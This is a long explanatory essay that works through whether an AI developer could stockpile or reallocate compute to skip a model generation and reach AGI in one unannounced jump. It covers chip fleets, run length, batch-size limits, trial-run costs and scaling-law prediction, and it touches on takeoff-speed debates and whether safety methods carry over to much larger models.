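# Saving Compute to Skip a Model Generation: Could AGI Arrive in One Unannounced Jump?

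## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of a human professional. Forecasters usually picture it arriving after a developer has released a series of successively better models, each giving everyone else some idea of what the next will do. One argument in AI forecasting is that a developer could instead save computing power, skip the model it would normally build next, and train a far larger one that reaches AGI before the public has seen anything close.

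Suppose a company's best model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the company normally uses about ten times as much compute for each new model. The next one would take 10²⁷ operations, and customers, rivals and governments would see how much the extra compute had improved it. Now suppose the company skips that model and later trains one with 10²⁸ operations, which is 100 times the compute of its predecessor instead of the expected 10. If AGI needs more than 10²⁷ operations but fewer than 10²⁸, it arrives in one jump.

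### What developers use compute for

"Compute" means computing power used for AI. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. It starts with pre-training, in which software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. In post-training, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces the behavior that scored well. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

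Companies pay for chips by the hour, so it helps to convert operations into chip-hours. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs achieve only part of that speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the pre-training of two Chinese companies' models. At 30%, one H100 does about 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 100 million chip-hours, or 50,000 H100s working for twelve weeks. At $2 a chip-hour, that costs $200 million. Real runs have reached this scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s between 90 and 165 days.

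That is a large amount, but it is a small part of the compute a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference (running finished models for users) and half to research and development. Anthropic, a rival developer, devoted a slightly larger share to research that year, spending $4.1 billion on training and R&D and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

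The research half mostly isn't training runs either, at least not the final runs that produce a named model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, tests of ideas before committing to them, and models that never came out. Add the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference in 2024 to its $5 billion of R&D, and final runs come to about 7% of the total. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so the share of actual operations is probably higher.)

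A developer could make its largest training run much larger. Epoch AI notes that a company with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. "Compute overhang" is forecasters' term for how much developers could quickly raise training compute if they chose to and were allowed to.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a twofold gain in efficiency counts as twice the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to post-train models to reason at length, which cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly ten, though this varies with the benchmark. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20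 million and $2 million. A hundredfold increase in effective compute therefore need not take a hundred times the chips, since it could come from ten times the operations and a method ten times as efficient.

### How big is a generation?

A model generation is the step from one flagship model to the next. The ratio of their training compute, r, is the useful measure of the step's size. Product names are a poor guide, since Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5.

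In the early GPT series, r was about 100. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that followed the old pattern would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, a million times as many as GPT-2's whole training run. GPT-2 therefore used about 10²¹. If each generation used 100 times as many as the last, GPT-3 would have used about 10²³ and GPT-4 about 10²⁵. Epoch AI's list of models known to exceed 10²⁵ does include the original GPT-4.

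Since then the steps have been much less regular. Epoch's range for GPT-4.5 works out at very roughly 90 to 400 million chip-hours, so somewhere between ten and forty times 10²⁵ operations, and a somewhat smaller multiple of GPT-4 if GPT-4 was well above that line. GPT-5 then very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes r less than 1. It was still the better model at many useful tasks, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller system. More broadly, Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even while the largest runs anywhere were growing fivefold a year. (The largest runs weren't producing the best models.)

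Outsiders can't work out r for the newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips in the company's largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". But the chip count doesn't give the total compute without the length of the run, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

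The size of a generation matters because skipping one means training model n+2 without having trained model n+1. If each generation uses r times the compute of the last, compute rises by r² in one step. With r at 100, that is a 10,000-fold increase, or nearly six years of growth at five times a year. With r at 10, it is a 100-fold increase, or a little under three years of growth. OpenAI publicly made a 100-fold step between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and another between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Two people who agree that a developer might "skip a generation" can therefore have in mind jumps that differ by a factor of 100, the larger without precedent in the GPT series and the smaller an ordinary release by the standards of 2023.

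### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a sudden gain on some measure, beyond what past progress would lead one to expect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sizes discontinuities by how many years of earlier progress they equal. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. (AI Impacts finds jumps of more than about ten years rare in the history of technology.)

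Under this definition, whether the company's 100-fold model is a discontinuity in compute depends on when it appears. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so that a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. If the model appears when everyone expected a tenfold one, it is 1.4 years ahead of trend, which is a discontinuity, though not a huge one. If the company instead waits until a second tenfold step would have been due, the model is exactly on trend, so there is no discontinuity, only a missing data point. Outsiders might be just as shocked, since the last model they saw from this company is nearly three years old, but only if no rival has released anything comparable in the meantime. Neither case settles whether ability jumps, because compute is only an input.

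A jump *to* AGI is different from fast growth *after* it, a distinction the researcher Ben Garfinkel drew in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). He calls the jump "sudden emergence", which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by an abrupt leap to extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes "explosive aftermath" as the hypothesis that AI improves extremely fast to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. People who talk about a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean. The argument about saved compute concerns only sudden emergence. It doesn't require AI to improve itself, so doubts about self-improvement don't weaken it, and evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't by itself support it.

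Skipping a generation also differs from skipping a release, where the developer trains the intermediate model but keeps it private. The two may look the same to outsiders, but a developer that has skipped only a release can study the intermediate model, try its safety methods on it and use it to plan the next run. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-4, which is a milder case than skipping a release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, before ChatGPT launched on a weaker model that November, and that OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. For about half a year there was a wide public-internal gap, meaning a difference in ability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

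It is also hard to say when the jump has reached AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that the term is "almost this blurry thing", and he told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes OpenAI has got there. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes him as unsure whether the model that crosses most people's threshold was the previous one, Astra or the next. If he is right, AGI is arriving through a series of announced models so closely spaced that the company's own president can't tell which one crosses the threshold. That is close to the opposite of a single unannounced jump. The question is more open under the stricter definition, which requires AI to do all cognitive work at a professional's level.

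### Where the idea came from

In older writing on AI, a hardware overhang meant that computers had become powerful enough for AGI before anyone had worked out the software, so whoever found the right program would have plenty of machines to run it on. AI Impacts discusses a related argument. Searching for an AGI design probably takes more compute than training one, which takes more than running one, so by the time the search succeeds there should be enough hardware to train and run AGI systems in great numbers. AI Impacts was not persuaded, mainly because a new design would normally replace software that was only slightly worse. It also argued that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it, unless the opportunity to do so appeared suddenly.

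The argument about saved compute can be read as an attempt to explain where that suddenness would come from. In its scenario, the software and chips already exist, but the opportunity goes unused because one developer has decided to wait.

Around 2020, this idea came up on forums where AI safety researchers were debating takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from modest abilities to transformative ones. Some commenters imagined a company putting 100 or even 10,000 times the usual compute into a promising design to see what it would do. The best-known dispute was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap, and Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that gradual progress would give people time to test AIs slightly below human level and win governments' support, while a sudden leap would give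 them little warning.

### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. A developer can save compute. It must be able to hold compute back in some form that still exists when the large run begins, and then concentrate it in that one run.
2. Engineers can train a model without first training its predecessor. They have to get a run of 100 times the old size to work with no experience of one at 10 times. Part of the dispute is whether checkpoints, the saved copies of a model partway through its training run, amount to the missing predecessor.
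3. Some developer would choose to do this, and so give up whatever the intermediate model would have earned and taught it. The extreme case is a straight shot, a plan to release no product at all before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
4. Ability would jump. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, size and data, and they describe smooth curves. The argument needs a long move along such a curve to carry a model from well short of AGI to AGI itself.
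5. Outsiders would get no warning from chip purchases, construction, leaks, rival models or anything else.
6. Safety methods need small steps. What developers learn from making one model safe would have to stop working, or become untrustworthy, on a model 100 times larger.

A critic doesn't have to reject every premise, and the consequences depend on which one is false. If premise 1, 2 or 3 is false, nobody skips a generation, though a developer could still surprise outsiders by skipping a release. If premise 4 is false, the company has spent a great deal of money on an unremarkable model. A critic could also accept the first five premises but think the outcome manageable because the safety methods would carry over.

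If six premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. These premises aren't quite independent, since a developer willing to skip a release would probably also work hard to keep outsiders from noticing.

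## What it means to save compute

Chip-hours can't be stored, so the first premise, that a developer can hold compute back and later concentrate it in one run, can't be literally true. A company that switches off a million H100s for a year gives up nearly nine billion chip-hours and ends the year with the same million chips it would have had anyway. "Saving compute" must therefore mean stockpiling chips or money, taking chips away from experiments and users, or letting one run go on for longer.

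Suppose a company's last model used 10²⁶ operations, or 100 million chip-hours. A model with ten times as much compute would need a billion chip-hours, and one with a hundred times as much would need ten billion. Skipping the smaller of these two models therefore frees only a tenth of the compute that the larger one requires. At $2 each, ten billion chip-hours cost $20 billion. For comparison, press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16 billion for all of 2025.

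### Stockpiling chips

A developer could store chips in a warehouse until it had enough, but it would gain little by not using them in the meantime, since it would still have them at the end, somewhat worn. Leaving them idle does little more than save electricity and perhaps attract less attention. It would make even less sense for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and would be paying rent on idle machines.

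Some things made with chip-hours, such as artificial training data and the results of experiments, can be stored for years. Developers already spend heavily on both, as Denain and Wu found, so neither is a new way to save compute. A half-trained model also preserves the compute that went into it, but finishing it later just makes for a longer training run.

### Stockpiling money

A developer can save money to buy compute later. Suppose its compute budget grows by a factor g each year, and call this year's budget 1. Last year's was 1/g, and the one before was 1/g². All the budgets to date add up to 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …, which equals g/(g − 1). If budgets triple every year, a developer that had never spent anything would have only 1.5 times this year's budget, because the early budgets were so small that they add little to the total.

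A rival that spent its budget each year still owns its old chips. If each year budgets triple and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, the rival's chips from last year provide 1/(3 × 1.4) of the computing power that this year's budget buys. Its chips from all years add up to 1/(1 − 1/4.2), or about 1.31, times what this year's budget buys, while the saver can buy 1.5 times that budget's worth. After years without a product or an experiment, the saver ends up with 14% more hardware, ignoring wear.

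Saving works better when budgets are flat. Over five years the saver has five budgets to spend at the latest prices, while the rival's purchases are worth 1 + 1/1.4 + 1/1.4² + 1/1.4³ + 1/1.4⁴, or about 2.85 budgets at those prices, so the saver gets 1.75 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by 1.35 times a year rather than 1.4, which slightly lowers the two advantages, to 13% and 1.67 times.

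OpenAI's compute spending grew from about $7 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If OpenAI had saved its 2024 and 2025 budgets, it would have about $73 billion to spend in 2026, or 1.46 times as much. But it would have had no new models to show investors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which investment pays for better machines, which produce more capable AI, which attracts users and more investment. A developer that opts out of this cycle probably can't count on its budget tripling in a year.

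A company that rents chips has no old ones to use, so the saver's advantage is the full 1.5 times. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out that because prices fall and training can run on many chips at once, renters have a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on a very large cluster. They limit this claim to runs that need a small fraction of the capacity on the market.

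A run this large wouldn't meet that condition. At $2 a chip-hour, $73 billion would rent almost 17 million H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Other customers were using those chips, and much smaller orders affect prices. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center called Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another. If the full amount were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 a chip-hour. The true price is lower, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

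### Moving chips to one run

Most of a developer's chips are not training its next flagship model, so reallocating them could make that training run much larger. If the largest run uses a share s of a year's chip-hours, devoting every chip to it for the whole year would make it 1/s times as large, or 20 times as large if s is 5%. If the fleet has also tripled since the previous model, the new run can be 60 times as large as the old one.

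We can estimate s for GPT-4.5. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply that training used about 63,000 H100s for four months, or 185 million chip-hours. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, which, assuming steady growth, provided 1.9 billion chip-hours over the year. GPT-4.5 therefore used about 10% of OpenAI's compute, for a ceiling of 10 times. Using spending instead gives a higher ceiling of 17 times, because at Epoch AI's typical prices the run cost about $400 million, or 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute that year. The two estimates differ because OpenAI's total spending divided by its estimated chip-hours implies a price well above the roughly $2 per chip-hour used for the run. Both estimates of s are above the illustrative 5%, so that figure was a little generous.

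(Shares of money or chip-hours are the right measure here, even though experiments often leave chips idle. Once a developer moves a chip to the large run, it works at the large run's efficiency.)

In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. This is only loose support for a ceiling of 10, since the company with the biggest machine often wasn't the one training the biggest model, and the comparison uses each machine's peak speed in whichever number format is fastest. But it suggests that single sites had spare capacity, as well as whole fleets.

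A ceiling of 10 for GPT-4.5 overstates how much reallocating chips could have enlarged the run, because it also assumes the run lasts all year. OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and GPT-4.5 was already using about a third of them. Moving every other chip to the run would have made it about three times as large, or two to five times given the uncertainty about the cluster. The other factor of three comes from running for twelve months instead of four. Because 1/s already includes that extra time, multiplying it by the gain from a longer run counts the time twice.

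The more important change since then is the size of OpenAI's fleet. By the end of 2025 the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, some 28 times the GPT-4.5 cluster, while GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This gap opened without any hoarding, because the fleet grew and the largest public run did not. That is the most realistic way for a developer to build up the means for a sudden jump. A pause on large training runs would have the same effect if chip purchases continued. GPT-6 Astra has since closed some of the gap.

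With its late-2025 fleet, OpenAI could have completed a run of 10²⁷ operations in three months using about a quarter of its chips. A run of 10²⁸ operations would have needed 4.6 million H100s for three months, more than OpenAI had. Spread over nearly nine months, it would have needed 1.6 million, or more than 90% of the fleet. OpenAI could therefore just about have trained the hundredfold model, if it did almost nothing else. That run would have been 20 times as large as xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations is the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure.

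### Running for longer

A developer that wants a finished model by a certain date has a reason not to start training more than nine months before it, because a later start means better chips and better methods. Sevilla and colleagues calculated the run length that best balances this benefit against the loss of training time. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is now a continuous growth rate rather than a yearly multiple. A run that starts at time S and finishes at time T performs a number of operations per dollar proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). For a fixed T, this is largest when g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length for the run is 1/g years.

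If only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.35 a year, g would be 0.30 and the best length would be more than three years. But Epoch AI also estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which raises g to 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the growth rates are uncertain. This assumes the developer fixes its methods and buys its chips at the start. In practice, it can add chips partway through. Sevilla and colleagues added that case to their analysis in May 2026 and got 10.2 months, using their original growth rates, which differ from the ones here.

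The result doesn't depend on competition, since a secretive developer with no rivals but its own deadline would face the same trade-off. It also isn't a hard limit, because under the simple formula a twelve-month run achieves about 94% as much as the best one.

The formula also shows that a developer gains little from a longer training run. Stretching a run from GPT-4.5's four months to 8.6 months roughly doubles the number of operations. But a four-month run with the same deadline could start later, with better chips and algorithms, so the gain in effective compute is only about 25%.

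Developers are already using up the option of training for longer. The length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the best length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, more compute has to come from more chips or better ones.

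### Why more chips can't fully replace time

Training software works through the text in batches and adjusts the model after each one. The next batch can't start until the adjustment is done. Within each batch, the calculation has to go through the model's layers in order, then back through them in reverse. Extra chips can share the work within each step, but they can't do the steps out of order.

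One remedy is to use bigger batches, so that each adjustment draws on more text and the run needs fewer of them. The benefit tapers off once the direction of the adjustment is clear. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a formula in which the progress from one step is a maximum divided by (1 + n/b), where b is the batch size and n measures how noisy the text is as a guide to that direction. A step makes half the maximum progress when b equals n and 91% when b is ten times n, so ten times the chips yield 1.8 times the progress per step. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats this formula as a useful intuition for where the benefit tapers off rather than an exact estimate.

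Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the turning point directly. They continued training from saved copies of two open models, with one billion and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using batches of different sizes. They looked for the largest batch that did no worse than smaller ones after the same amount of text. That batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The pattern was similar for both models, so making a model bigger doesn't by itself seem to allow bigger batches. According to earlier work they cite, training on more text might.

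A hundredfold jump in compute usually means training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, the useful batch size grows only about 2.2 times, so the run needs 4.6 times as many steps. The model also has nearly twice as many layers. Together, the extra steps and layers make the sequence of operations that must happen in order almost nine times as long. To finish in the same time as its predecessor, the run has to get through these operations about nine times as fast.

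Chips also have to exchange results, and each chip spends more of its time doing so when the work is split more finely. For a three-month run with H100-era technology, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that efficiency starts to drop significantly above about 10²⁸ operations. Beyond that, ten times as many chips deliver only about five times the output. At around 10³¹ operations the run becomes impossible, because unavoidable delays of a few microseconds each add up to more than three months.

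These limits are rough, and they rise with the square of both the run's length and the batch size. A run of nearly nine months could therefore be about eight times as large as a three-month run before losing efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch size of four million tokens. If Merrill and colleagues' figure of 17 million holds for far larger models, the limits would be about 17 times higher. The hundredfold model is therefore probably feasible on these grounds, with more margin at nine months than at three.

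The chips also need to be connected, and a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents isn't a single cluster. OpenAI rents compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's fleet combines Nvidia chips with ones designed by Google and Amazon, which would presumably make a single run across all of it even harder. Anthropic's largest known site at the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what a nine-month run of 10²⁸ operations requires.

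The performance of leading AI supercomputers is increasing 2.5-fold each year, according to Pilz and colleagues. About half of this growth comes from more chips and half from better ones. Cost and power needs have both roughly doubled each year. If the trends continue, the largest single machine will have the equivalent of a million H100s in mid-2027 and three million in mid-2028, so one site could host the hundredfold run by around the end of 2027. Until then, a developer would have to link several sites. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, so it is possible, at least at that scale. Pilz and colleagues expect it to become more common as companies struggle to find enough power in one place.

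### What the diverted chips were doing

If OpenAI had put all of its research chips into the run at the end of 2025 and kept the rest serving customers, it would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents, since about half its compute went to R&D. That would have been enough for 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 8.6 months. To reach 10²⁸, it would also have needed more than 80% of the chips that were serving around a billion users.

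Taking compute from customers would have been extremely expensive. In 2024, OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in revenue while spending $1.8 billion on inference, so each dollar of compute taken from customers would have cost about two dollars in sales. Some customers would have moved to a rival and stayed there. OpenAI would also have lost this income just as a $20 billion training bill came due.

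Taking chips from research costs less money but slows algorithmic progress. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, partly because developers run so many experiments. If a developer's progress depended entirely on its own experiments, stopping them for 8.6 months would leave its methods 2.2 times less efficient than they would otherwise have been. The real loss would be smaller because some ideas come from elsewhere. It would affect the model after the large run, but not the large run itself, whose methods are mostly fixed. The developer also can't skip the experiments that come before the large run, including the trial runs that show whether the plan works.

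A company behind the frontier might give up less. Denain and Wu suggest that such a company can learn from the leaders which ideas work, run fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. Their evidence is thin. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't really, and without its video models, MiniMax's share of spending on final runs falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. Followers are also too small for this to matter much yet. MiniMax's whole R&D compute budget for a year was $141 million, which at $2 a chip-hour pays for a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, smaller than GPT-4.5's.

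OpenAI has faced a mild version of this choice. Epoch AI thinks the company probably decided against using more compute for GPT-5 because that would have taken more time, when it was under strong market pressure.

### How large a skip each route allows

The table takes GPT-4.5 as the predecessor, since it is the frontier-scale run with the best public estimates.

| Route | Gain in the size of the largest run |
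|---|---|
| Stockpiling chips | None |
| Stockpiling money | 1.1 times for an owner and 1.5 for a renter if budgets triple yearly; about 1.7 for an owner after five years of flat budgets |
| Moving every chip to one run | About 3 times (2 to 5) |
| Running for 8.6 months instead of 4 | About 2 times |
| Waiting while the fleet grows | About 4 times for each year, at OpenAI's recent pace |

Moving every chip to the training run and running it for longer would together increase training compute about sevenfold. So a developer that has just completed a run as ambitious as GPT-4.5 can't immediately skip a generation, even one that takes only ten times as much compute, whatever it is willing to sacrifice. After one year of fleet growth, it could train with nearly 30 times the compute of its last run, and after two years, a little over 100 times.

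But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so it rises a hundredfold in 2.9 years anyway. The all-in developer starts its run after two years, and the run takes four or five months longer than the last one. It gives up nearly all its research and revenue in the meantime to get a model with 100 times the training compute perhaps half a year ahead of trend. It would gain more if its previous model had been small relative to its fleet, as a 10²⁶-operation model would have been at the end of 2025. A developer content to stay on trend can skip the intermediate model while giving up much less. A fleet four times the size of OpenAI's in late 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁸ operations in nine months with less than a quarter of its chips.

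Waiting may become less rewarding. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while fleets grow fourfold, the slack in each fleet shrinks by a fifth every year. The fleets are also growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and, at these rates, have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow, unless global spending on AI hardware more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

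Skipping a generation of the old GPT kind, with r at 100, would mean going from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations in one step. That would take nearly nine months on 160 million H100s, about ten times as many as were running in the world at the end of 2025. No developer could do this by saving money, moving chips or running them for longer.

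## Training a model without building the one before it

A developer with enough chips for the hundredfold run still has to make it work. Engineers normally test a training method at a smaller scale to find out whether it will work at a larger one, and a developer that skips a generation gives up the largest and most informative of these tests.

Commenters on Daniel Filan's *Security Mindset and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), a post about whether AI will gain power gradually enough for engineers to fix its faults as they appear, argued about whether anyone would skip a model generation. One expected abrupt switches between methods. BERT, a language model from 2018, wasn't much better than older designs on small datasets, but it gained more from extra compute. The commenter imagined OpenAI finding another method like this and giving it 100 or 10,000 times the compute out of curiosity. Another replied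 that a 10,000-fold increase would be unprecedented, and asked why OpenAI wouldn't test the method with a 100-fold increase first, since this would add only 1% to the cost. The first commenter accepted that developers try new methods at a small scale first, but doubted that they would scale up slowly enough for everyone else to adapt.

### What a trial run costs

The intermediate model needs 1/r as much compute as the large one, where r is the ratio of compute between generations. Skipping it frees compute equal to 1% of what a 10,000-fold run needs and 10% of what the hundredfold run needs, which is $2 billion out of $20 billion for the hundredfold run.

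Developers usually want several trials of increasing size. If each trial uses a tenth of the compute of the next, the whole series uses 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9, or about 11%, of the large run's compute. The biggest trial accounts for nine-tenths of that.

| Trial run (operations) | Cost | Share of the large run | Increase still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | $2 billion | 10% | 10 times |
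| 10²⁶ | $200 million | 1% | 100 times |
| 10²⁵ | $20 million | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 10²⁴ | $2 million | 0.01% | 10,000 times |

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the chance of wasting the large run. If a failure would waste the whole $20 billion, a $2 billion trial pays for itself when it lowers the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points. But engineers rarely lose a whole run, because they can restart from a saved checkpoint. If a typical failure wastes a quarter of the run, the trial has to lower the chance of failure by more than 40 points, which would be hard to achieve.

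So the commenter's reply is very strong against a 10,000-fold run, where the same calculation requires an improvement of only four points, and weaker against a hundredfold one. A developer making the smaller jump might reasonably run a trial of 3 × 10²⁶ operations instead of training a full intermediate model, for 3% of the cost. This calculation leaves out any revenue from the intermediate model and anything the developer would learn from it beyond whether the next run is likely to fail.

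Time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A developer waiting for its fleet to grow can do the intermediate run while it waits.

### What the missing model would have provided

Before a run starts, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the software adjusts the model after each batch of text. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes compute. The best values can change as models grow. Engineers can try dozens of combinations on a small model, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. The company instead developed training methods that behave predictably at many sizes, so it could choose settings using small models. Training an intermediate model would let engineers test those settings at a size much closer to the final model's.

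An intermediate run would also expose rare faults. Suppose a software fault occurs once every billion chip-hours on average. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100 million chip-hours, so it has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A run of 10²⁷ has a 63% chance, and a run of 10²⁸ would encounter the fault about ten times. A developer that goes straight from the smallest run to the largest will therefore probably first encounter the fault with $20 billion at stake.

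Other faults depend on how many chips work together, and engineers can look for them without training an intermediate model. A three-day rehearsal on all 1.6 million H100s that the large run needs would use about 115 million chip-hours, or roughly 1% of the run.

OpenAI tested its new training system on an earlier model before training GPT-4. According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's page announcing the model, the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a new supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. It trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system, then found and fixed some bugs. The GPT-4 run was more stable than any the company had done before, though we can't tell how it would have gone without the test.

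OpenAI trained models of intermediate size on the way to GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 came before GPT-4. The hundredfold steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 are therefore not precedents for a developer scaling up a hundredfold with nothing in between.

An intermediate model can also help train its successor. OpenAI used GPT-4 to create training data and to improve classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. It also built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for errors in ChatGPT's code. Digital Trends reported OpenAI's finding that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. A developer that skips a generation has to do this work with a model that used a hundredth of the new one's compute, which affects both training data and supervision. Its researchers also have to plan and debug the largest run in the company's history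 with a weaker assistant than the skipped model would have been.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

GPT-4 is the best historical evidence that small runs can replace some of this. OpenAI wanted to predict the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so it trained smaller models with the same methods and fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes.

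OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code from a fit to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss matched closely. Models using a ten-thousandth of the hundredfold run's compute would cost about $2 million each.

Errors in the exponent matter more the further the developer extrapolates. Suppose the true exponent is 10% smaller than the developer's estimate. A tenfold increase in compute then removes only as much loss as the developer expected from a 7.9-fold increase, and a hundredfold increase removes only as much as expected from a 63-fold increase, since 100^0.9 is about 63. The hundredfold model would be somewhat worse than expected, but not disastrously so, and the developer could allow for the shortfall.

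A more serious limit is that the formula describes models whose training goes properly. It can't predict that a chip will corrupt a calculation or that a learning rate will be too high. It does help engineers notice such problems, because they can investigate if the actual loss diverges from the expected loss.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method required every smaller model used for the prediction to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail, which is what a developer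 hoping to reach AGI in one step would most want to know.

In another test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome went against the odds. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly expected it to do worse. A year later, researchers could predict loss quite well but were still struggling to predict abilities, as the title of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) suggests.

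Post-training is even harder to test on small models. It reinforces behavior that succeeds, so the model has to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem in one of every ten attempts, a thousand attempts produce about a hundred successes. If it succeeds once in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce none. A developer that had tried today's reasoning methods on a model as weak as GPT-2 would probably have concluded that they didn't work.

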